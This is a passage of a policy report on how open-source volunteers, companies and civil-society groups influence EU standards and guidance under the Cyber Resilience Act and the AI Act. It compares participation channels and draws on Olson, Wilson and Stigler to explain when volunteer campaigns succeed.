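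The standards apply only to manufacturers, but they can affect volunteers indirectly. Suppose a standard required thermostat companies to use only libraries with a published security policy. A volunteer who maintains a date library would have no new legal duty, but a thermostat company that uses it would soon ask for a policy or look for another library.

Private organisations write these standards, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law once the Commission has approved them and published their references in the EU's Official Journal.

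The Commission's request for CRA standards includes a new requirement that the standards bodies plan how the open-source community will take part and later report evidence that it did. Aertsen called this promising in *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards* (2024) but did not expect it to be easy, because standards bodies work through national delegations, charge for participation, or both. Vilas Gomez, who works for OpenForum Europe, says the request also pressures developers to organise themselves.

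### One working group for a scattered community

The Eclipse Foundation launched the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group (ORC) in September 2024. Its members write specifications based on what open-source projects already do, and hope that standards bodies will adopt them.

ORC can also get into meetings that individual projects can't, because Eclipse has formal liaison status with the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Eclipse also takes part in ETSI and in the expert group that advises the Commission on the CRA (Harris, 2025, *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Welcomes New Members and Provides First Resources*). By August 2025 ORC had more than 50 members, and Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and GitHub had just joined. Harris quotes a GitHub manager who praised Eclipse for getting the community "to speak with one voice in Brussels".

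The Eclipse Foundation's *Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group Charter* lets companies pay for more say in the group's decisions. A company with revenues above €1 billion pays €50,000 a year to be a strategic member, in addition to its Eclipse membership fee. It then gets a seat on the steering committee and another on the committee that approves specifications. Foundations pay the working group nothing and elect at least three members of each committee, plus one more for every five strategic members after the first. Individual developers who work on the group's projects can join for free but have no seats of their own.

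Once ORC has four strategic members, they outnumber the foundations' representatives. Approving a specification takes two thirds of the votes, so foundations have some protection while the group is small. With eleven strategic members, the specification committee would normally have 18 seats. The strategic members and the one representative of other paying companies would then hold 12 votes, enough to approve a text without any foundation's support.

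ORC is still much easier to approach than a trade association. Its mailing list has a public archive, so the date library's maintainer could read the discussions right away. NLnet Labs joined as a foundation member despite Aertsen's earlier warning about neatly organised communities. He saw that some members wanted to work out what an open-source steward has to do, a question that mattered more to NLnet Labs than standards for manufacturers.

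The Eclipse Foundation (2025) lists six formal contributions that ORC made in the first half of 2025. They covered the definitions of important and critical products, two CEN-CENELEC drafts, open-source hardware, the revision of another EU cybersecurity law, and the Commission's planned guidance on open source under the CRA. ORC could not publish its comments on the guidance because only the expert group could see the draft. Most affected developers therefore could not check what ORC was saying on their behalf.

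### Six weeks to comment on the CRA guidance

A draft of the guidance became public on 3 March 2026. That day Juan Rico, who manages ORC, announced open meetings to discuss it and told the mailing list that the expert group would get further explanations the next day (quoted in Shanda, 2026). Members of the expert group could therefore question officials about the text when everyone else had only begun to read it.

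The consultation closed on 13 April, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray. Anyone could reply for free, but six weeks is short for a volunteer. The maintainer at FOSDEM who had two hours a month for open source would have had about three hours to read the draft and respond.

ORC tried to make this easier. Rico (2026) posted the group's comments as a spreadsheet for others to reuse, and reminded them to change the organisation's name in the first column. This saves volunteers time, but officials who receive the same comment ten times may reasonably count it once. The consultancy Inno³ and CNLL, the French association of open-source companies, wrote a separate contribution based on their own guide to the CRA (Inno³, *Contributing to the European Commission’s upcoming CRA guidance*).

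OSI calls the final guidance of July 2026 "a direct result" of the community's dialogue with the Commission, both through ORC and in separate talks. It does not name a passage that changed because of a comment, but the claim is plausible, since ORC commented on an early draft in 2025 and again on the public one. The most striking result is that a company can be both the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. That suits both ORC's corporate members and CNLL's small firms, so it is unclear from this result who persuaded the Commission.

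ORC's next project could matter more to volunteers. The Eclipse Foundation (2026) planned to propose a system for the CRA's voluntary security attestations that year and to clarify what manufacturers must check before using open-source code.

### ETSI puts its drafts on the web

ETSI normally admits only employees of its member organisations to its meetings. In December 2024, a participant on ORC's mailing list wrote that they were talking to ETSI about bringing in open-source projects under OSI's membership (*hEN for open source software compliance Annex III and Annex IV* (2024)). In July 2025, Aurora asked a mailing list of network operators for an open-source expert to join the drafting (*Interested in CRA standards for network management systems?* (2025)). Her team had found a way for a community member to become an ETSI delegate without working for an ETSI member.

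ETSI also has a letter of intent with OSI's European chapter. The letter's public record, ETSI's *Letter of Intent with OSI (Open Source Initiative)* (2026), names Simon Phipps as a contact but marks the full text as restricted.

ETSI then put many of its vertical drafts online, including those for operating systems, routers, antivirus programs and password managers, so that anyone could read and comment on them. OSI says that it and other organisations had pushed for this. According to ETSI's *How to comment on the draft standards?* (2026), the consultations came much earlier than is usual for standards. People could comment on GitLab, a software development website that many open-source developers already use, and ETSI promised to publish its decision on every comment.

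ETSI required commenters to identify the passage, propose exact new wording and briefly justify it. It would note a comment without proposed wording but not act on it. A maintainer who sees that a requirement makes no sense for a library with one author may not know how to rewrite it in the language of a standard. ETSI also asked people not to write comments with AI language models, because of possible copyright problems, which ruled out one quick way to produce the required wording.

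The open consultation also became less useful to volunteers after 16 April 2026, because anyone who wanted ETSI to consider a comment before the first edition then had to send it to their national standards body as well. ETSI offered to explain how to do this.

ETSI then began the formal approval procedure, sending the 17 final drafts to 41 member organisations, including the national standards bodies, over the summer. Comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, depending on the product, and final versions were due by December (Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*). ETSI did not appear to have published any final versions by 5 December. Each will still need the Commission's approval after publication.

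ETSI's drafting was more open to volunteers than any other standards work on the two laws. Taking part required a membership, months of negotiation and people willing to attend the meetings, none of which a small project could have supplied alone.

### "Not only unfortunate, it's a disaster"

CEN and CENELEC are writing the horizontal standards, which cover far more products, and they kept their working meetings closed. In September 2025, ORC's mailing list carried an announcement that one of the two bodies' groups would discuss open source that Wednesday. Timo Perala of Nokia, ORC's co-chair, called it unfortunate that not everyone interested could attend.

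Salve Nilsen, a volunteer in the security group for CPAN, the main archive of libraries for the programming language Perl, replied that this was "not only unfortunate, it's a disaster". He argues in *Open source will be discussed in CEN/CENELEC WG9 PT3 call* (Nilsen, 2025) that only well-organised and successful communities take part in the discussion. Each of these communities depends on many smaller projects, some with huge numbers of users but only one or two developers.

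Nilsen argued that manufacturers will need the help of volunteer maintainers. A company that checks the date library before using it wants accurate information about the library and, if something goes wrong, a quick answer. The CRA can't compel an unpaid maintainer to provide either. If the standards make cooperation tedious, volunteers will find it easiest to do nothing or quit, and the companies that depend on the library will suffer.

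Lars Francke, another participant, agreed with him but thought nobody could change the system in time for the CRA. He pointed out that more people could comment during a public enquiry starting around November, though he admitted this was "too little and too late". Nilsen answered that the texts were already taking shape and that small projects should speak up before the enquiry.

He was right about the timing, because a committee has usually spent months on its compromises before a public enquiry and has little wish to reopen them. But open meetings alone would not have brought in the small projects. Nilsen himself wrote that the maintainers he talks to almost always shrug at the CRA and ask why they should care. Someone would have had to go to them with a short, specific question, such as how they would like to receive vulnerability reports.

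ORC did comment on drafts of the horizontal standards, according to an Eclipse Foundation update, but its feedback depended on people who had the time and permission to see the drafts.

### Who writes the standards for AI?

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is writing the standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Earlier EU product standards covered things like whether a toy catches fire. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, for instance by specifying how a company should check for bias in a program that sorts job applications.

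Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to find out who sits on the committee, which does not publish a list. Its researchers searched LinkedIn and other public pages and identified 143 people:

- 54 from companies
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from universities and think tanks
- 13 from civil society

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. The Observatory admits that the list is incomplete and relies on what people say about themselves online.

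In February 2026, however, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts (European Commission). It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, whose results are on a platform that requires a login.

Both figures could be correct. The Commission had told the Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were 200, and none of the experts the Observatory missed worked for a company or consultancy, the commercial share would fall to 39%. Some consultants may also have described themselves as independent. But in January 2025, two months before the questionnaire, the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because there is no public list of the experts.

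A headcount also doesn't show how the committee decides. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Two of the 89 members of the British committee that prepares the national position came from civil society.

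The EU funds four groups as a partial counterweight. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for their work on standards of all kinds. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, receives €1.65 million. ETUC leads a task group on making JTC 21 more inclusive, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, but neither can vote on the final drafts. A non-profit expert outside the four groups told the Observatory that just getting access to documents had taken nine months.

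The commercial participants did not always get their way. American and other large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. That standard mainly addresses risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people. Experts on the committee objected, and the Commission also judged the standard unsuitable.

The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delays, but they offered no proof. The delay in standards later became one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, so companies gained time whether or not anyone had planned it.

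### The Ombudsman's answer on secrecy

The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

In reply to the Ombudsman's questions, CEN and CENELEC said that, under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part in the work. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also noted that every draft goes through a public enquiry, which people can take part in through their national standards body.

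The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that drafts and minutes are not EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying the stricter rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to a ban, but it is not a reason to keep the public from knowing which company employs an expert.

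Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and the European Commission (2025) described its involvement as "much more than usual". Yet the Commission told the Observatory that the responsible department had no documents on the experts' affiliations. The platform those officials use shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission supervises the standards bodies and reviews the content of their standards before approving them. She encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, but these aren't binding, and most of the drafting has already been done in private.

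### Two codes of practice

A standards committee could not have written the details of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in time, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice that developers can sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part and that the Commission received 430 submissions.

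Independent experts chaired the drafting, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. This arrangement was better for outsiders than JTC 21's, because the people writing the text did not work for the companies that would have to follow it. But developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants could not attend.

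The drafts were public. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list, which still included cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The final code followed in July 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* blames large technology companies for weakening the rules on advanced AI. A shorter list of risks did suit those companies. But the chairs also had a legal reason to narrow the list, because the Act defines systemic risk by the dangers of the most capable models, and discrimination is common in simple programs too. It is unclear from the drafts whose arguments led to the changes.

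Companies that sign the code continue to meet the Commission through a "Signatory Taskforce", which held its fourth meeting in 2026 to discuss copyright and the chapter on safety and security. These meetings will partly influence how officials interpret the code. Groups that don't develop models cannot sign it, so they need another way to reach the same officials.

The second code, from 2026, covers marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed it before the legal duties began to apply that August (European Commission). OSI helped develop the code but does not say what it asked for or got.

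### Sixty scientists and 174 advisers

The AI Act also created two permanent advisory bodies. One, the Scientific Panel, has 60 experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. The Commission selected them for expertise, with no more than three from any country, and it publishes their names, biographies and declarations of interest (European Commission).

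Outsiders can't simply join the panel, but they can send evidence to its members, who include Bengio and Adam Gleave, the head of the non-profit Far.ai. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so outsiders may never learn what advice the AI Office received.

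The Advisory Forum is meant to represent society more widely. It advises the Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Its membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with large ones. The Commission must also consult it before requesting standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). But the Commission made its requests to JTC 21 in 2023 and 2025, before the Forum existed.

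Applications for the Forum closed in September 2025. In April 2026 it had still not been set up, and a group of 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office to establish it and publish a timetable. They complained that discussions were continuing through narrower channels that favoured institutions and industry (CADE's *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum*). On 1 June the Commission announced 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants. The complaint may have sped this up, but the Commission had to appoint the Forum anyway.

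Because of the delay, the Forum gave no structured input on the guidelines for high-risk AI or on the amendment to the Act, as ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out. ECNL is a non-profit that works on the rights of civil society and has a seat on the Forum. The Forum's first meeting was due on 19 June, three days after Parliament had approved the amendment.

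ECNL counts 36 members registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and considers this too few. The figure is only a rough measure of balance, because it may leave out non-commercial academic members and can include trade associations that are registered as non-profits but represent companies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial ones. The members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

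Open source has at least one advocate on the Forum. Zuzanna Warso holds a seat for Open Future, the think tank behind the April 2023 letter on the AI Act (Open Future (2026)). The five permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The standards bodies can therefore take part when the Forum advises on requests for their own work, while open-source developers have no permanent seat.

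### The channels compared

The ratings below are from the point of view of a volunteer or small non-profit. Timing is good if outsiders can comment before others have largely settled the text, and cost is good if one person can take part without paying or travelling. Openness covers who may join and who may read the documents. Effect is good only if a public record links comments to decisions.

| Channel | Timing | Cost | Openness | Traceable effect |
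|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on CRA guidance | Fair: after the first draft | Good: free, but only six weeks | Good: anyone | Fair: draft and final text are public |
| ORC Working Group | Good: comments on early drafts | Good for the mailing list; up to €50,000 a year for a guaranteed seat | Good, except for confidential drafts | Fair: many comments are public |
| CRA expert group | Good: sees drafts first | Fair: needs staff time | Poor: members only | Poor: confidential comments |
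| ETSI's CRA standards | Good: unusually early drafts | Fair: free, but requires exact wording | Good for drafts, fair for meetings | Good: promised a published decision on each comment |
| CEN-CENELEC's CRA standards | Poor: public enquiry comes late | Fair for the enquiry, poor for the drafting | Poor: closed meetings | Poor: closed working papers |
| JTC 21's AI standards | Poor: public enquiry comes late | Poor: fees, travel and years of work | Poor: no public list or minutes | Fair: rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 |
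| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Good: several public drafts | Fair: free, but takes months | Fair: separate workshops for developers | Fair: visible changes, unclear causes |
| Code on AI-generated content | Good for OSI, which helped develop it | Fair: needs staff time | Fair: OSI came by invitation | Poor: OSI names no change |
| Scientific Panel | Good: can raise new risks at any time | Fair: needs recognised expertise | Fair: public names, confidential work | Poor: no public link from advice to decisions |
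| Advisory Forum | Poor: missed the 2026 amendment | Fair: a two-year commitment | Fair: about one in four applicants got in | None yet |

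## When can scattered volunteers outweigh industry?

The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Agence Europe, 2025). Meta alone spent €10 million, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) gives a later figure of €73 million, but this covers only large technology companies, so it doesn't mean that spending fell.

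The €151 million is about 400 times OpenForum Europe's entire 2021 budget. Open-source groups still got much of what they wanted on both the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the AI Act, so either money matters less than it seems to, or most of it wasn't spent opposing them.

### Is a consultation worth a week's work?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to defend their members' shared interests. His later summary, *Collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to a farmers' organisation, and his dues alone are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A farmer who cares only about his own income therefore does not pay.

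Suppose a clearer exemption in the CRA would save the date library's maintainer €2,000, and a careful reply to the consultation takes a week of work worth €1,500. Suppose also that one good reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of securing the exemption. Writing it pays off for the maintainer only if

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the reply succeeds, *b* is the benefit to the person who writes it and *c* is the cost of writing it.

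| Who writes the reply | What they would save | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date library's maintainer | €2,000 | €2 | €1,500 |
| A company with many affected products | €5 million | €5,000 | €1,500 |
| 100,000 maintainers, if they could act as one | €200 million | €200,000 | €1,500 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a maintainer who spends a week on a reply would need a 75% chance of success to break even, and no single reply is that likely to succeed. For all maintainers together, the week would be worth more than a hundred times its cost. Yet only the company writes a reply, although the maintainers together have forty times as much at stake.

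Splitting the cost doesn't solve the problem. A thousand maintainers could hire someone for the week by paying €1.50 each, but each payment would raise the chance of success by only one in a million, which is worth a fifth of a cent to the person paying.

Olson saw two ways for groups to overcome free-riding. The first is to stay small. If ten identical members share a benefit, each gets a tenth of what their own effort achieves, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. The second is to use selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether someone contributes. For example, some farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives.

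Open-source groups had some protection against members leaving the lobbying to others. Twelve organisations signed the April 2023 letter on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), few enough that the others would notice if one did nothing. Companies that join a foundation can get board seats and a say in its projects, and their fees help pay for policy work. Volunteers rarely get anything comparable for lobbying.

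The date library's maintainer was exempted without doing anything. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", because the member with the most at stake does the work and the others benefit without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* similarly notes that a small subgroup may gain enough from something to provide it, even when it also helps a much larger group. But whoever does the lobbying also chooses what to ask for, so the maintainer benefits only where their interests match those of GitHub or a foundation.

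Olson's argument assumes that people are self-interested, so it is an odd fit for volunteers. They already repair strangers' software in the evenings, and Aertsen spent 17 months on the CRA. But people who enjoy programming don't necessarily enjoy reading draft laws, and most of the maintainers Nilsen talks to are indifferent to the CRA, much as Olson would have predicted.

### Where the costs and benefits fall

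An organised group may still lose to a better organised opponent. The political scientist James Q. Wilson therefore sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. Gustavsson explains the scheme in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), and the names below appear in Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
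|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, a policy benefits one industry and places a small burden on everyone else. The industry organises quietly and usually wins. In entrepreneurial politics, a policy benefits the public and places the burden on a few firms, which have every reason to resist. Such laws pass when politicians turn the subject into a public cause, often by casting a company as the villain. For example, the United States passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses.

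The CRA as a whole is closest to entrepreneurial politics, because manufacturers pay and everyone who uses their products benefits. Its open-source exemption instead benefits many maintainers and some companies, and spreads any extra risk thinly over millions of users. Hardly anyone had enough to lose to organise against it.

Gustavsson's main objection is that costs depend on the starting point from which they are measured. A high top tax rate takes from a few people and gives to many when compared with having no income tax, but a cut from 65% to 60% gives to a few at the expense of many when compared with last year's rate. Similarly, the exemption was a large gain for maintainers compared with the Commission's draft, but it only preserved what they had before the CRA.

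### What would prove capture?

The economist George Stigler thought client politics was the normal case. In *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. He gave the example of American railways, which feared competition from trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler thought voters seldom stop such rules because people who have to vote on everything have little reason to study any one subject.

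Wilson was unconvinced. For *The Politics of Regulation* (Wilson, 1980), his students went to study government agencies and test capture theory against what they found. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also object to Stigler's habit of inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone speaks of capture:

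- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

They also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it.

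Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Mistral and large technology companies captured the AI Act meets part of this test. The companies clearly lobbied hard, and the final duties were weaker than Parliament had wanted. But Parliament's text did not necessarily serve the public interest, and the lobbying may not have caused the weakening. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because the most capable models still have binding safety duties.

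Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl make a similar claim about the EU's Digital Omnibus, the package that included the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Their analysis, listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), compares the package with lobbying messages from large technology companies. A close match is evidence of influence, but officials can independently reach the same conclusion as a lobbyist. The same caution applies to the CRA, because much of the evidence for the campaigners' influence is also a match between their objections and the final recitals.

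Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than an industry can capture a rule, and open-source groups should be examined for capture too. The strongest candidate is the rule that lets companies assess their own open-source firewalls, which resembles an earlier request from OpenForum Europe. But the resemblance doesn't show that the request led to the rule.

### Does business usually win in Brussels?

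Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, used text-analysis software to compare the consultation replies that 2,696 interest groups sent to the Commission on 56 issues. A group's success depended on the size of its coalition relative to the other side's and on how much attention the issue received. The characteristics of individual groups made no systematic difference. This is encouraging for small organisations that can find allies. The CRA campaign had many allies, from digital-rights groups to trade associations.

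Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, disagree with her about the kind of group. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and identified 112 disputed issues. The officials placed each group's position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final result and the situation that would have existed without a new law. An actor's score is

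*s* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

where *x* is what the actor wanted, *R* is the situation without a law and *O* is the outcome. In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no new limits (0), environmental groups wanted strict ones (100), and the result was 75. The manufacturers therefore scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

| Average score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
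| All issues | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament legislates jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Citizen groups did better than business overall, but business did well on issues that drew little public attention and where Parliament had little power. Parliament had full powers over both the CRA and the AI Act, which, based on these figures, should have helped citizen groups.

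The formula makes business look weaker than it may be. A company that wants no law can never score above zero, however much it waters down a proposal, and 36% of the business actors were in this position. Open-source maintainers would have had the same problem: if they wanted no duties under the CRA and got none, they would score zero, as if their campaign had achieved nothing. Dür and colleagues chose this baseline to measure gains and losses over the whole legislative process, and they say that they measured success, which can come from luck, rather than influence.

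They also looked only at proposals the Commission had already made, nearly all of which had attracted some press coverage. If companies persuade officials not to propose a law at all, their greatest successes are missing from the data. A later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes more modestly that business is no more influential than other interests. That is easier to reconcile with Klüver's result, and neither finding supports the idea that the biggest budget normally wins.

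### Capture in AI policy

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI, using language models to extract the sources that commenters cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This runs against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. The study also found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

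This finding covers only comments, and companies that can get meetings may not need to comment. The sample also leaves out most of the people who resemble volunteer maintainers. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, because such comments rarely contain much substance. They also did not measure whether the evidence changed anything. They cite another researcher's analysis of 854 American rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text.

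*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation, including private meetings, jobs for former officials and recruiting small firms to oppose a policy, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common argument in companies' favour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

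The list is useful for knowing what to look for, and several items on it fit Mistral's campaign. But Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and 25 of their 100 articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on the subject. Identifying instances also took judgement. The two people reading each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. A company that calls a law "red tape" is trying to influence it, but under Carpenter and Moss's test this is not capture unless the law changes. Birhane and colleagues' call to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than their data.

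### Software patents, 2002 to 2005

Free-software developers had run a much larger campaign in Brussels before either of the recent laws. In February 2002 the Commission proposed a directive on patents for "computer-implemented inventions". Copyright already stopped people from copying a program, but a patent can also stop them from using the same method, even if they have never seen the program. A volunteer could therefore infringe a patent without knowing it.

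The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), a network of programmers and small firms, led the opposition to the directive. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition, and some projects closed their websites for a day in protest. Large companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Microsoft lobbied for the directive. They had the money to apply for patents and the lawyers to defend them, which most small firms lacked.

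In September 2003 Parliament rewrote the proposal so that it excluded most software from patents. The Council removed most of these changes, and the text returned to Parliament for a second reading. On 6 July 2005 Parliament rejected it by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions.

The size of that majority is misleading, because on the day of the vote both sides wanted the directive rejected. Michel Rocard, Parliament's rapporteur, had proposed amendments that would again have restricted software patents. Large companies feared these might pass, and many preferred no directive to a restrictive one. EICTA, the trade association that later became DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the rejection. The volunteers had made the companies' preferred law too risky to pursue, but the European Patent Office continued to grant patents for many inventions that involve software.

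### Copyright, 2016 to 2019

The Copyright Directive gave open-source and digital-rights groups both a win and a loss. In 2016 the Commission proposed that websites hosting large amounts of users' uploads do more to keep out copyrighted works. The final Article 17 requires these websites to make their best efforts to get licences and to block works that rights holders have identified. Opponents argued that large websites could do this only with automatic filters, which cannot reliably recognise a parody or a quotation.

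Filters would have been especially awkward for code-hosting websites, where identical files are normal because programmers constantly reuse one another's work under licences that allow it. OpenForum Europe and the Free Software Foundation Europe ran a campaign called Save Code Share, and GitHub lobbied too. Legislators exempted platforms for developing and sharing open-source software from the duty, along with non-profit encyclopedias such as Wikipedia.

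The wider campaign against filters was far bigger, with about five million petition signatures and tens of thousands of demonstrators in German cities. In July 2018 the full Parliament rejected its committee's negotiating mandate, something no challenge achieved in the 2019–2024 term. But record companies, publishers and many artists wanted the filtering duty because they expected it to increase their licence income. Google opposed it, which gave the campaign a rich ally but also gave opponents an excuse to dismiss protesters as Google's helpers. In March 2019 Parliament approved the directive, with the filtering duty still in it, by 348 votes to 274.

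### What the winning campaigns had in common

The table compares the four laws, with the two copyright disputes on separate rows.

| Dispute | What was at stake, and for whom | Aim | Business allies | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patents | Stronger patents for large firms; legal risk for developers and small firms | Rewrite the law, then block it | Small software firms | High among programmers, lower elsewhere | Law blocked, existing patents unaffected |
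| Copyright: filtering | Income for rights holders; liability for platforms; blocked uploads for users | Block a duty | Google and other platforms | Very high | Lost |
| Copyright: code platforms | Filtering costs for platforms; blocked code for developers | Build an exemption | GitHub | Low | Won |
| CRA | Manufacturers' duties for maintainers and foundations | Build a better exemption | GitHub, trade associations, small firms | Low outside the software world | Mostly won |
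| AI Act | Duties for people who publish AI models | Build an exemption | GitHub, Hugging Face; Mistral also wanted lighter rules | High for the Act, low for the exemption | Partly won |

Every campaign had business allies, including the one that lost, so allies can't explain the results. Publicity doesn't explain them either, because the campaign with the most signatures and the largest demonstrations failed, while the exemption for code platforms passed with little public attention. Publicity may still have been essential in the patent case, where small firms had to turn a technical subject into a political one.

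Asking for an exemption worked better than trying to block a rule. All three attempts to win an exemption succeeded at least partly, while one of the two attempts to block a rule failed. Legislators can grant an exemption more easily because it lets them keep their law and still satisfy the critics.

The results best fit the explanation that volunteers succeeded when no powerful opponent still had much to lose at the time of the decision. Record companies and publishers would have lost income without the filtering duty and fought for it to the end, but they lost almost nothing when GitHub was exempted. No industry needed unpaid maintainers to carry a manufacturer's duties under the CRA. In the patent case, the large companies stopped defending the directive once they might lose from it. The AI Act's exemption excluded models with systemic risk, where Parliament had the strongest reasons to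 resist an exemption.

On this reading, volunteers seldom outweighed a determined industry. They mostly won where industry agreed with them, was divided or didn't care. The patent campaign came closest to an exception. Wilson's scheme suggests that the easy wins were also easy because the people an exemption might harm, such as a hospital's patients, are many and unorganised. Their absence from the debate therefore doesn't show that the exemption is harmless.

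Four laws cannot establish any of this. They are well-known cases in which open-source groups fought hard, so the sample leaves out laws that hurt volunteers without anyone noticing. There are more possible explanations than cases, and a pattern is easy to find once the results are known. The cases also influenced one another. GitHub learned from the copyright dispute, and drafters reused wording from the CRA proposal in the AI Act. The two copyright disputes make the fairest comparison because the same legislators settled both in the same law, but one pair is very little evidence.

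Even the clearest defeat was close. Before the final vote on copyright, members of the European Parliament voted 317 to 312 against considering amendments that might have removed the filtering duty. Several members then said they had pressed the wrong button, enough to have reversed the result. Parliament recorded their corrections, but the vote stood.

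## What does this mean for AI safety input to EU rules?

AI safety organisations are charities, think tanks and research groups that want to prevent severe harm from AI. In 2022 and 2023, they asked the EU to make its rules cover more, while open-source developers asked to be left out. These requests conflicted over general-purpose models, and each side got part of what it wanted.

### Getting general-purpose models into the AI Act

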